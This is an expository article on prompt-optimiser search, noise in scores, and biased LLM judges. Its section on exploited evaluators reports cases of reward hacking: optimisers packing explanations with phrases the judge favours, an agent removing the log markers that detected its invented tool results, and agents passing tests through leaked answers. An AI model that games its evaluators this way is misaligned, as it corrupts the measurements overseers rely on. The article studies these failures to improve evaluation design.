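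GEPA's low score may have a simpler cause. By default, GEPA rejects a rewrite that scores the same as the original. Programs that fail to compile score zero, so if the original and its rewrite both failed, GEPA would discard the rewrite even if it had fixed nine errors out of ten. If Ren and colleagues kept this default, GEPA would have gone back to its starting program after every failure, whereas DSPy continues from the latest attempt and its error messages. Ren and colleagues also point out that GEPA's method of keeping prompts that lead on different tasks has no use with only one task, because the pool of parents shrinks to the single best program.

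DSPy's result also conflicts with the theory. In the worst case that Ren and colleagues analyse, sequential revision, which DSPy uses, is far slower than a search that keeps track of its best candidate. In this experiment, DSPy solved more tasks than the two rival methods that keep a collection of candidates.

A program that compiles can still fall well short of what VeriBench requires. Ren and colleagues print one that POLCA produced for squaring a number. It states six theorems, but in place of each proof it has the Lean keyword "sorry", which lets a program compile with the proof missing. On the *VeriBench* launch page, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research also invites readers to judge programs by whether they state the right properties as well as by whether they compile.

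The benchmark has since grown to 884 tasks. Its score now falls sharply if a program is weak at any stage, whereas the formula above gives partial credit for each stage passed. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues) argues that test-based benchmarks have repeatedly needed strengthening because programs that passed still contained bugs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had limited knowledge of Lean, so much of its search went into getting programs to compile. A newer model might pass the first two stages almost immediately on the easy tasks. Nearly every comparison would then depend on the judge's grade, and re-measuring scores would matter more than it did in these experiments.

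### KernelBench

The fourth benchmark gives further evidence that POLCA's advantage doesn't depend on noise. Ren and colleagues chose 16 matrix-multiplication tasks and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write code to run on a graphics chip. The score is the share of tasks for which the optimiser found a correct program faster than the standard PyTorch version:

score = (1/16) × number of tasks with a correct program and a speed-up above 1.

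Each speed measurement averaged five executions, which removed most of the timing noise before the optimiser received the score. POLCA did best for a given number of parallel steps, and also when the programs had to reach only half of PyTorch's speed.

This evidence is weaker than the compilation results because each optimiser was run only once. One task changes the score by 0.0625, so a lucky rewrite on one or two tasks could explain a visible gap between curves. POLCA also didn't consistently beat GEPA when Ren and colleagues compared them by the total number of evaluations.

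### Parallel steps and metric calls

The main charts count evaluation steps. One step includes all the evaluations an optimiser runs at the same time, so the number of steps roughly measures waiting time. The number of metric calls reflects the cost more closely.

The choice matters because the optimisers run different numbers of evaluations in parallel. On tau-bench, POLCA runs its five parents on two tasks in one step and up to five rewrites on the same tasks in the next, for as many as 20 conversations in two steps. GEPA runs one parent on two tasks and then one rewrite on the same two, for four conversations in two steps. If it accepts the rewrite, a third step adds ten validation conversations, for a total of 14. After the same number of steps, POLCA may have used two to five times as many conversations as GEPA.

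An engineer who wants a result by tomorrow may accept the extra metric calls, but the charts that count those calls are more useful to one with a fixed budget. In these charts, Ren and colleagues found that POLCA still finished strongly but could lag behind sequential methods early on. On VeriBench, it was slightly behind DSPy at first. With ten calls, DSPy can revise a program ten times in a row, learning from each failure, while POLCA might test five programs in each of two steps.

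POLCA uses so many calls partly because it re-measures scores, and the benefit of doing so has to be weighed against the extra rewrites those calls could have produced. Most of the additional calls don't show up in a chart that counts only steps, because the repeated evaluations run in parallel.

### What the ablations remove

Ren and colleagues ran an ablation of POLCA on the ten tau-bench tasks, removing its similarity filter, its summariser or both, with six seeds for each version. Both parts improved the results substantially. All these versions kept updating the running means, so the ablation doesn't show how much re-measurement contributes.

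The filter's success offers some indirect support for averaging, since a smaller pool leaves more conversations to average for each score. Ren and colleagues also varied the distance threshold ε on tau-bench and VeriBench. Results were worst with ε = 0, while a large ε made the search faster at first but lowered its final score. But a filter would help even if scores were perfectly accurate, because testing a near-copy usually wastes a call. The ablation doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of better averages.

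Their experiment compared running means with predictions of success learned from embeddings. Picking the prompt with the highest measured mean did better, on average over three runs, for every amount of training data they tried.

This shows that measurements of a prompt are more useful than these predictions from its text. It doesn't show that measuring a prompt ten times over several rounds is better than measuring it ten times at the start. For a partial answer, researchers could use the same data to choose one prompt by its first few scores and another by its full running mean, then retest both. This would test only the final choice, because the running means had already influenced which prompts the search created.

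### The missing comparison

A decisive ablation would change only what POLCA does with new scores. One version would update the running means as usual. The other would keep each candidate's first score unchanged but still rerun the leading candidates every round to collect transcripts for the next rewrite. Both would use the same number of conversations, the same filter and the same summariser. If the first version produced better instructions, the updated scores would be the cause.

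A further version could update the means but show the language model only old transcripts, which would measure the value of fresh feedback. Another could score each new candidate on ten tasks and never measure it again.

| Version | Conversations for a new candidate | Later scores | Transcripts for rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POLCA | 2 | Update the mean | New |
| Frozen scores | 2 | Ignored | New |
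| Old feedback | 2 | Update the mean | Old |
| Larger first test | 10 | None | Old |

The last version is important because a score frozen after two conversations is a weak baseline. Any prompt that succeeded in both would keep a perfect score for the rest of the search. GEPA and OpenEvolve freeze their scores after ten conversations. Re-measurement is worthwhile only if it also beats a more careful first measurement within the same total budget.

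All four versions should choose their final candidate the same way, for example by retesting the leading candidates on new tasks. Otherwise, a version could lose because it returned a worse prompt than the best one its search found. Researchers should then compare the returned prompts on held-out tasks.

They would also need many more runs. If the held-out score of the final prompt varies between searches with a standard deviation of 0.03, an experiment with six runs of each version has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05 at the usual 5% level. All the optimisers' gains on held-out tau-bench tasks were smaller than that. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 35 runs of each version.

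The POLCA preprint doesn't compare re-measured scores with frozen ones. In their lay summary for ICML, Ren and colleagues credit re-measurement, the filter and the summaries together. The ready-made searches in AgentOpt's documentation of the Trace library don't isolate the effect of re-measurement either, since they vary the number of candidates, proposals and stored programs instead of freezing scores.

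## Whether less noisy selection yields better programs

The case for measuring candidates again rests on four claims:

1. Noise puts some candidates in the wrong order.
2. Choosing by the wrong order makes the returned program worse.
3. Measuring candidates again corrects the order.
4. This does more good than spending the same evaluations on new candidates.

The claims about ordering candidates are mostly sound, though ranking by running means can prevent candidates with unlucky early scores from being measured again. The claims about the final program and the budget need evidence from whole searches, because a search can recover from a wrong choice and each repeated measurement leaves less of the budget for other work.

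### Larger selection sets

Hu and Tang reduced the noise by using more selection tasks. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in writing before the main runs. Small Qwen models then produced four rewrites of their own one-sentence instructions in each of 20 rounds. The loop accepted the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction on the selection set, which had 16, 64 or 256 tasks depending on the version. Each version had eight runs with different random seeds. The failures the model saw came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scores.

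The table shows the average result on 600 held-out tasks, in percentage points. TREC and Banking77 are the question-sorting tasks from earlier, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. Inflation is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out score.

| Task and model size | Held-out gain with 16 tasks | With 64 | With 256 | Inflation with 16 tasks | With 64 | With 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
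| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points with 16 tasks to 1–5 points with 256. The instructions themselves clearly improved only on TREC, where the larger set added 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

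So wrong choices make the final program worse in some searches. On TREC, the damage seems to have come mainly from missed improvements. With 16 tasks, the smaller model's eight runs accepted 22 rewrites in total, four of them harmful. With 256 tasks, they accepted 46, eight of them harmful. The share of harmful rewrites was about the same, but the runs with 256 tasks accepted about twice as many rewrites.

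Better scores can't help if the language model has nothing better to offer. In a separate Banking77 run that scored every candidate on held-out tasks, none of the small model's first rewrites and only 4% of the later ones improved on the incumbent. When a model with 14 billion parameters wrote the instructions for the small one, TREC gains rose to 26.1 points with 16 selection tasks and 32.8 with 256. The stronger writer with 16 tasks therefore did slightly better than the weaker writer with 256, which had used 16 times as many evaluations. (The runs with the stronger writer had five seeds instead of eight.)

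Many engineers start from an instruction that is already good. Hu and Tang also ran searches with a newer Qwen model, starting from the result of one of its earlier TREC searches. Over eight runs with 16 selection tasks, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 tasks, the reported gain was 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6. The difference in held-out accuracy is encouraging but uncertain, and half of these runs were added after the first results were known.

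None of these experiments tested repeated scoring by a noisy judge. The scoring rules were deterministic, and the loop stored each instruction's result on each task, so repeating an evaluation would have returned the same score. The noise came almost entirely from the choice of tasks. Extra measurement could be more valuable for an agent whose runs vary, because there is more noise to remove.

### How a lucky incumbent can protect a search

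When a loop reuses its tasks, a lucky incumbent keeps its inflated score (lock-in), and later rewrites must beat that score. If it is ten points too high and a rewrite's score is accurate, the rewrite must be more than ten points better to win. A rewrite that succeeds on the same tasks as the incumbent shares some of its luck, so it can win with a smaller improvement.

In Hu and Tang's main runs with 16 tasks, the incumbent's inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's error. Later rewrites therefore had to beat an inflated score, but it is unclear how many good ones were rejected as a result. In the runs that scored every candidate on held-out tasks, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out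 tasks fell only to 16%. Most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out comparison, so many of them may have been noise.

Removing lock-in made one set of searches worse. When Hu and Tang drew 64 new TREC tasks in every round, three runs accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 when the tasks stayed the same. The share of accepted rewrites that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%, and the held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This is weak evidence, because each version had only three runs and the runs with new tasks had fewer valid rewrites per round. A possible explanation is that when most rewrites are harmful, an acceptance threshold that is too high blocks more bad changes than good ones.

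Scores on the new tasks replaced the old scores instead of adding to them, so the result is stronger evidence against discarding old scores than against averaging.

### Evolutionary theory on both sides

Long before language models wrote the candidates, researchers in evolutionary computation were asking whether a search should measure its incumbent again. Many of their proofs concern the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which holds one string of zeros and ones, flips some bits at random to make a new string, and replaces the old string if the new one scores at least as high. In a test problem called LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero.

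Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied this problem under prior noise, which alters a copy of the string before the evaluator scores it. In their simplest version, the noise flips one randomly chosen bit with probability q. If the algorithm also changes one bit at a time and never re-evaluates its incumbent, it finds the all-ones string of length n, on average, within about

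(1 + q) × n² / (1 − q)² rounds.

With q = 0.5 the bound is 6n², compared with n² without noise. Earlier work shows that if the algorithm instead rescores the incumbent in every round, the time grows faster than any polynomial in n unless the noise rate is at most of the order of (log n)/n².

Their experiments used strings of 512 bits and noise that flipped an average of one bit per evaluation. Without re-evaluation, all 128 runs found the best string within the limit of 100n² rounds. With re-evaluation, the best strings found averaged less than 10% of the maximum score.

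Antipov and Doerr explain that a stored score that is too high does limited harm, because the algorithm can soon find a string whose true score is that high. Re-evaluating a good incumbent can give it a low score, and the algorithm then accepts a worse string and loses progress.

This explanation depends on the noise model. Suppose q is 0.5 and a 100-bit string begins with 50 ones and a zero. Noise raises its score only by flipping that zero, which happens in 0.5% of evaluations, but lowers it by flipping any of the 50 ones, which happens in 25%. A prompt with a true rate near 0.5, however, is about as likely to score too high as too low, and a language model may not soon find a prompt whose true rate is as high as an inflated score. The theorem shows that frozen scores can be the better choice, but not that they are better for prompts.

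Re-evaluation here also means replacing the old score with one new score each round. Averaging several scores can reverse the result. In OneMax, a string's score is the number of ones it contains. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier proofs that averaging three evaluations per string is enough to solve OneMax in polynomial time, even if the noise flips a bit in every evaluation. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) reports other proofs that averaging also works against additive Gaussian noise, which is closer to the noise in a prompt's average score.

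On LeadingOnes, more averaging helps only up to a point. If the noise flips one bit in every evaluation, Qian and colleagues report that the running time is exponential with one evaluation per string, polynomial with about n⁴ log n, and exponential again with n⁵ or more. With strings of length ten, for example, the all-ones string always loses a one before scoring, so its scores average 4.5. A string of nine ones followed by a zero sometimes has its zero flipped to a one, and its scores average 4.6. Very precise averages therefore rank the all-ones string lower, whereas moderate noise sometimes ranks it higher.

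The best way to combine repeated scores also depends on the noise. Bian, Qian and Yu (2019), in *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization*, show that the median can be a better choice than the mean under some kinds of noise. In simulations with several objectives, *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) found that the best resampling strategy depended on the noise distribution. Resampling mattered even when Gaussian noise was small.

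### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

Another way to avoid mistakes is to demand stronger evidence before replacing the incumbent. PACE, by ZayxShawn, treats each decision as a series of bets. The incumbent and the rewrite attempt the same tasks, and PACE ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it on the rewrite each time the results differ, so

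wealth = 1.5^wins × 0.5^losses.

PACE accepts the rewrite once the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. PACE can check the wealth after every task and stop early without raising this risk.

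Eight wins and no losses are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The improved shop agent, whose true rate is 0.2 higher than the earlier version's, wins on 27% of shared tasks and loses on 7%, so PACE would need about 50 tasks on average to accept it. Smaller improvements are harder to detect. If two prompts have true rates of 0.5 and 0.4 on every task, the better one wins 60% of the bets. With half the wealth staked on each bet, long-run growth requires winning more than 63%, so PACE would accept the better prompt less than half the time, however many tasks it had. Staking a fifth of the wealth would fix this, but PACE would then need about 300 tasks on average to decide.

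The guarantee applies to one rewrite, chosen in advance and tested on new tasks. It no longer holds when the loop reuses tasks, because earlier results on them have influenced the choice of incumbent and the language model's next rewrite. Suppose the model has seen a customer ask how many T-shirt options the shop has, and adds the answer to the prompt. The rewrite will win the bet on that customer even if it is no better for anyone else. Choosing the best of several rewrites before the test also biases the bets in its favour. Even on new tasks, the 5% limit applies to each rewrite separately, so a long search can still accept several useless ones.

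ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover reusing problems, and tests that case by experiment. With 40 reused maths problems and no large improvement available, PACE accepted fewer than one rewrite per run on average, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

A second experiment planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large gain. PACE accepted that change and nothing else. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PACE and the simpler loop that accepted every measured improvement both gained 57 percentage points. With 3 billion parameters, PACE gained 74 points and the simpler loop 54, but the loop's results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. A paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the simpler loop 18. PACE therefore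 prevented useless changes more reliably than it improved the final prompt.

In their main study, Hu and Tang compared simple greedy acceptance with three other rules. The first was McNemar's test, a standard significance test on the tasks where the two results differ. The second, select-then-confirm, chose a rewrite on half the tasks and required it to win on the other half too. The third used a pilot run to estimate how much rewrites usually help, and accepted a rewrite only if its expected true gain was positive.

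None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test ended 7.4 points lower for the smaller model on TREC and 12.3 points lower for the larger one, because it accepted almost nothing.

The pilot-based rule had looked better in single decisions on new tasks. A greedy decision with 16 of these tasks lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better. The pilot-based rule accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, while greedy acceptance did so in 44%. PACE changed accuracy by 0.02 points per decision, since 16 tasks rarely produce the wins it requires. In a whole run with reused tasks, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance accept fewer rewrites, so a stricter rule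 mainly rejects improvements.

### Better scores or more candidates

MIPROv2 writes its instructions before the search begins, so a larger validation set doesn't reduce how many it can try. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, the prompts it returned gained 11.4 points on held-out tasks with 256 validation tasks and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set did better in all five pairs of runs. More reliable scores led to better choices, but 24 trials took 6,144 evaluations with the larger set and only 384 with the smaller one.

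GEPA had the same number of metric calls whatever the size of its validation set, so more accurate scores meant fewer prompts. After 1,000 calls on TREC with 256 validation tasks, it reported a gain of 15.9 points and really gained 18.9. That is no better than the 19.2 points it gained with 16 tasks, when it reported 38.8. The larger set made the report honest without making the prompt better. A longer search gave much the same result:

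| Validation tasks | Prompts in the pool after 2,250 calls | Reported gain on TREC | Held-out gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

With 16 tasks, GEPA tried about ten times as many prompts as with 256, which seems to have made up for choosing among them less accurately. But the count of metric calls leaves out the computation used to write prompts. The searches with 16 tasks requested about 107 rewrites from the language model, compared with ten or fewer for those with 256, so the smaller set did not necessarily take less computation to reach the same result.

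Hu and Tang also tested different ways of dividing a fixed 256 evaluations per round between candidates and tasks. In one TREC experiment, the final gain was 16.7 points with a single rewrite tested on 256 tasks per round, 24.2 with eight rewrites on 32 tasks each, and 14.6 with 16 rewrites on 16 tasks each. Each figure comes from only two runs, and the differences are within the variation between runs, so the results do not establish that a balance between candidates and tasks is best.

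An engineer could also use the budget to restart the search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search methods from 40 random seeds for 200 iterations each, on five tasks. They then calculated the expected best score for every combination of seeds and iterations. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model servers, EvoX did best with four seeds and 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds and 22 iterations each.

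The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of seeds. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between servers, EvoX was last with one seed and first with 40. The evaluators for PRISM and Cloudcast are deterministic, so these differences come from luck in the search, and repeated scoring would not have helped. Running new seeds sometimes improved the results a lot. With a noisy evaluator, an engineer would still need accurate scores to pick the best of 40 results.

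Running more tasks per round can also give the language model more examples to learn from. Nie and colleagues tested this on eight reasoning tasks by showing an optimiser the results of one, three or five examples before each rewrite. All versions made the same number of rewrites, so larger batches used more examples in total. Held-out accuracy was highest with one example on three tasks, with three examples on three tasks, and with five examples on two. Mean accuracy was 37% with one example, 32% with three and 36% with five. Larger batches often helped early in the search, but the advantage didn't last. The experiment varied the evidence used to write prompts, not the precision of the scores used to choose them, so it provides little evidence about noise, but it does show that feedback from extra evaluations doesn't reliably improve results enough to justify running them.

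EvalAlloc is the clearest case of better measurement being worth the extra evaluations: it carefully measures a few finalists after the search has stopped producing candidates.

### A small audit set

An engineer who has to use a small selection set can still check whether the search worked. Hu and Tang did this by scoring the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses on its candidates.

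Across 151 such runs, the gain reported by the loop was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Adjusting the reported gain with a formula like the one for the winner's curse needed no extra evaluations and removed most of the bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points.

The average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so an audit of 64 tasks is often too small to distinguish a useful improvement from none. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred tasks. Comparing the two versions of the shop agent takes a similar number, because 64 shared tasks with one conversation each would leave a standard error of 6.8 points in the estimated difference.

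## What repeated scoring cannot correct

If an optimiser keeps scoring a candidate on the same tasks, its running mean becomes very precise. For candidate c, it approaches

limit(c) = quality(c) + b(c) + d(c).

Here quality(c) is how good the candidate's work really is over all tasks, b(c) is the evaluator's average error on that work, and d(c) is how much better the candidate does on the selection set than on tasks in general. Repeated scoring does not remove b(c) or d(c).

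*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an error does not affect the ranking if it is the same for every candidate. Errors that favour some candidates over others distort the ranking, and an optimiser can keep writing candidates until it finds some that benefit from them.

### A judge that favours long answers

Suppose one prompt produces short answers with a true quality of 0.60, and another produces verbose answers with a true quality of 0.55. An LLM judge adds 0.1 to verbose answers, so its average grades are 0.60 and 0.65. If grades are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, an optimiser that compares average grades chooses the better prompt about 43% of the time with one grade per prompt, 29% with 10 and 4% with 100. The chance falls because averaging reduces the random error in the grades but not the judge's bias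 towards verbose answers.

| Gradings of each prompt | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

With the biased judge, every further grading makes the optimiser more certain of the wrong ranking.

Real judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions and scored each judge's preference, with positive numbers meaning a preference for the longer version. Three judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons, and about 57% after rewriting had made the lengths nearly equal. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can contain more information.

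### Searches that exploited their evaluators

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review and code assessment. One judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a faulty clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with stock phrases packed with words the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified faults no more precisely than before.

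These are single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, so the percentages are rough. But rerunning an unchanged set typically changed the result by at most one case, so there was little noise to average out, and repeated scoring would have confirmed the false improvement.

Errors outside the judge can have the same effect. In another of Wahi's loops, a software fault had labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the evaluator counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In a third loop, the optimiser was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's new output, so it recorded a 3 for everything. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference grades than the judge's real ratings,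 so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the placeholder.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied exploitation in a controlled experiment, running GEPA on three tasks with known loopholes. In one task, a Qwen model has to link two words by a chain in which each neighbouring pair occurs in a common phrase, and list every reason a pair might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole response and grades the pairs, so a model that criticises its own answer honestly risks losing points. A prompt can therefore raise the score by telling the model to leave the criticism out.

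Biddulph and Carroll measured true quality separately. For the word chains, one judge saw the chain without the commentary, and another rewarded genuine self-criticism. Across the three tasks, GEPA generally raised the reward it was maximising while the true reward fell. Biddulph and Carroll told the optimising model to look for loopholes in these runs, because frontier models seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. The experiment therefore shows that a search can exploit a weak judge, but not how often this happens without such an instruction.

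Evaluators that run code can have loopholes too:

- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searched for rules that choose what a language model keeps in a limited memory. One evolved program kept everything, and the evaluator didn't check the limit.
- In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a program had to balance work among the specialised parts of a model, called experts. It achieved a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.
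- The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, was supposed to stop inventing the results of tool calls. One version removed the log markers that the test used to detect them.

### Several judges

An engineer can average the grades of judges from different model families. In the example above, adding a second judge whose grades don't depend on length halves the average bonus for verbosity to 0.05, and the two prompts tie. Adding a third judge that deducts 0.05 for verbosity lowers the average bonus to 0.017, and the better prompt scores higher.

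Using a panel of judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In Wahi's code assessments, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. If other models also overrate tidy-looking code, a panel of them will make the same mistake. An optimiser can also search for wording that raises the whole panel's scores.

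Better instructions for a single judge may not help much. Wahi rewrote a code judge's marking scheme four times without raising its exact agreement with the reference grades. Asking for the explanation before the grade then raised agreement from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories (42.6% to 51.9%). This gain could be partly due to chance, and a calibrated model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference grades.

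### Calibration against human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's pass rate by measuring how often the judge is wrong. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q1 the judge's chance of accepting a correct answer, and q0 its chance of rejecting an incorrect one. The judge's expected pass rate is

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ),

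which gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, a system that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and the formula corrects this to 50%. People have to label some outputs so that the engineer can estimate q0 and q1. The method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled outputs as on those it grades later.

The human labels limit how precise the estimate can be. If people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in this example, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. Having people grade 200 random answers without a judge would give 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges made the estimates more precise than human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences. GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision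 on AlpacaEval, an easier case.

The correction also can't change an optimiser's ranking of candidates if q0 and q1 are the same for all of them, because the corrected score always rises with the raw score. It only divides the difference between two candidates' scores by q0 + q1 − 1, which makes the difference larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong a comparison can be when the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw grades of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimate close to zero, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++, another method that uses separate labels, correctly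 put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. No correction fully made up for the judge being barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

Fiedler compared models, but two prompts can differ in the same way if one produces text that the judge scores wrongly. Optimisation makes this more likely, because it favours prompts whose outputs the judge scores too highly. Labels collected for the starting prompt may therefore be out of date by the end of the search. Labelling outputs from every candidate would be too expensive, but an engineer can afford to label those from the starting prompt and one or two finalists.

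### Executable checks

An output's style does not affect a program that tests it, but the program checks only what its author thought of. The evaluator in the memory experiment was missing one line, which would have compared the number of items kept with the limit. Engineers usually discover such gaps after a search has exploited them.

Some precautions make exploitation harder. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends limiting the language model to small edits, because it exploited the evaluator more often and more subtly when it rewrote whole files. In the Darwin Godel Machine experiments, the agent cheated more often when it could see the code that checked for invented tool results. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads each program that passes evaluation, and programs it flags can't become parents. That agent is an LLM judge,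 so it has the weaknesses described above.

Checking the evaluator before the search helps but doesn't catch every loophole. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's users had an agent that reviewed their set-ups for known loopholes, yet exploits remained common. One program defined its own list type and changed what its length meant.

Wahi found one answer leak through a faulty test case. Its answer key treated an ordinary full stop as a contract violation, so no agent could pass without cheating. Agents that had found stored answers on the computer passed all 47 cases, including this one. Agents with the same instructions but no access to the files passed 68.1%. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. They reveal leaked answers, but they don't reveal whether a judge favours verbose answers.

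### Exact scores on reused tasks

Now suppose the evaluator makes no errors and the optimiser can repeat conversations without limit, so it can measure each prompt's exact pass rate on its ten customers. Suppose also that 20 prompts are equally good over all customers. Different instructions suit different requests, so let a prompt's pass rate with any one customer differ from the other prompts' by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2.

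Averaged over ten customers, these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2/√10 = 0.063. The best of the 20 prompts therefore scores about 1.87 × 0.063 = 0.12 too high, even though the measurement is exact. With 100 customers, this error falls to 0.04.

The error grows faster when each new candidate builds on earlier results. Suppose the language model could add any of 20 lines to the prompt. On the ten customers, each line raises or lowers the pass rate by 0.02 with equal probability, and the effects add up. Over all customers, none of the lines has any effect.

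If the optimiser writes 20 complete prompts in advance, each with a random half of the lines, the best scores about 0.08 above the original. If it instead tries the lines one at a time and keeps each one that raises the score, it also tests 20 prompts, but it ends up with about ten lines and a score 0.20 above the original. Neither prompt is any better for new customers. The second search scores higher because it uses each result to decide what to try next, which fits the prompt much more closely to those ten customers.

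An optimiser that reads transcripts can also learn details of the tasks, such as a customer's name or the number of T-shirts in stock. This may explain why POLCA's gain on tau-bench was much larger on the ten training tasks than on the others. Reused tasks also inflated the scores in Hu and Tang's loops, where scoring was deterministic.

Other searches show similar gaps, though reuse is not the only possible cause. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final candidate's test score was below the search's best validation score in 115 of 162 runs, but the test tasks may have been harder. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the evolved programs improved less on test data than they had during the search. Wahi tuned a judge to 80% agreement on 15 repositories, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of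 54. If the 15 are part of that set, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

### The reusable holdout

Held-out tasks give an unbiased score the first time an engineer uses them. If the engineer then changes the search based on the result and tests again, the tasks gradually become another selection set.

The classical answer is the reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). Their algorithm compares a candidate's average score on the selection set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the selection score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. The noise hides the details of individual holdout tasks from the search, and there is a theoretical bound on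 how much overfitting can result.

The method needs a large holdout set. In a set of ten pass-or-fail tasks, changing the result of one task changes the score by 0.1, and noise large enough to hide that change would also hide most real improvements.

Wahi uses a simpler restriction, under which the optimiser never sees the held-out cases. The loop records only their overall pass rate after each round, as a warning of overfitting. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two more cases passed, but Wahi takes the results as evidence that the improvement generalises.

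### SIREN

SIREN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates performance after a search has finished. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of tasks that the search has not used. It splits the pool in half at random, scores every candidate on one half, and uses these scores to give the candidates weights:

weight(k) = e^(s_k/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ), summed over all candidates j.

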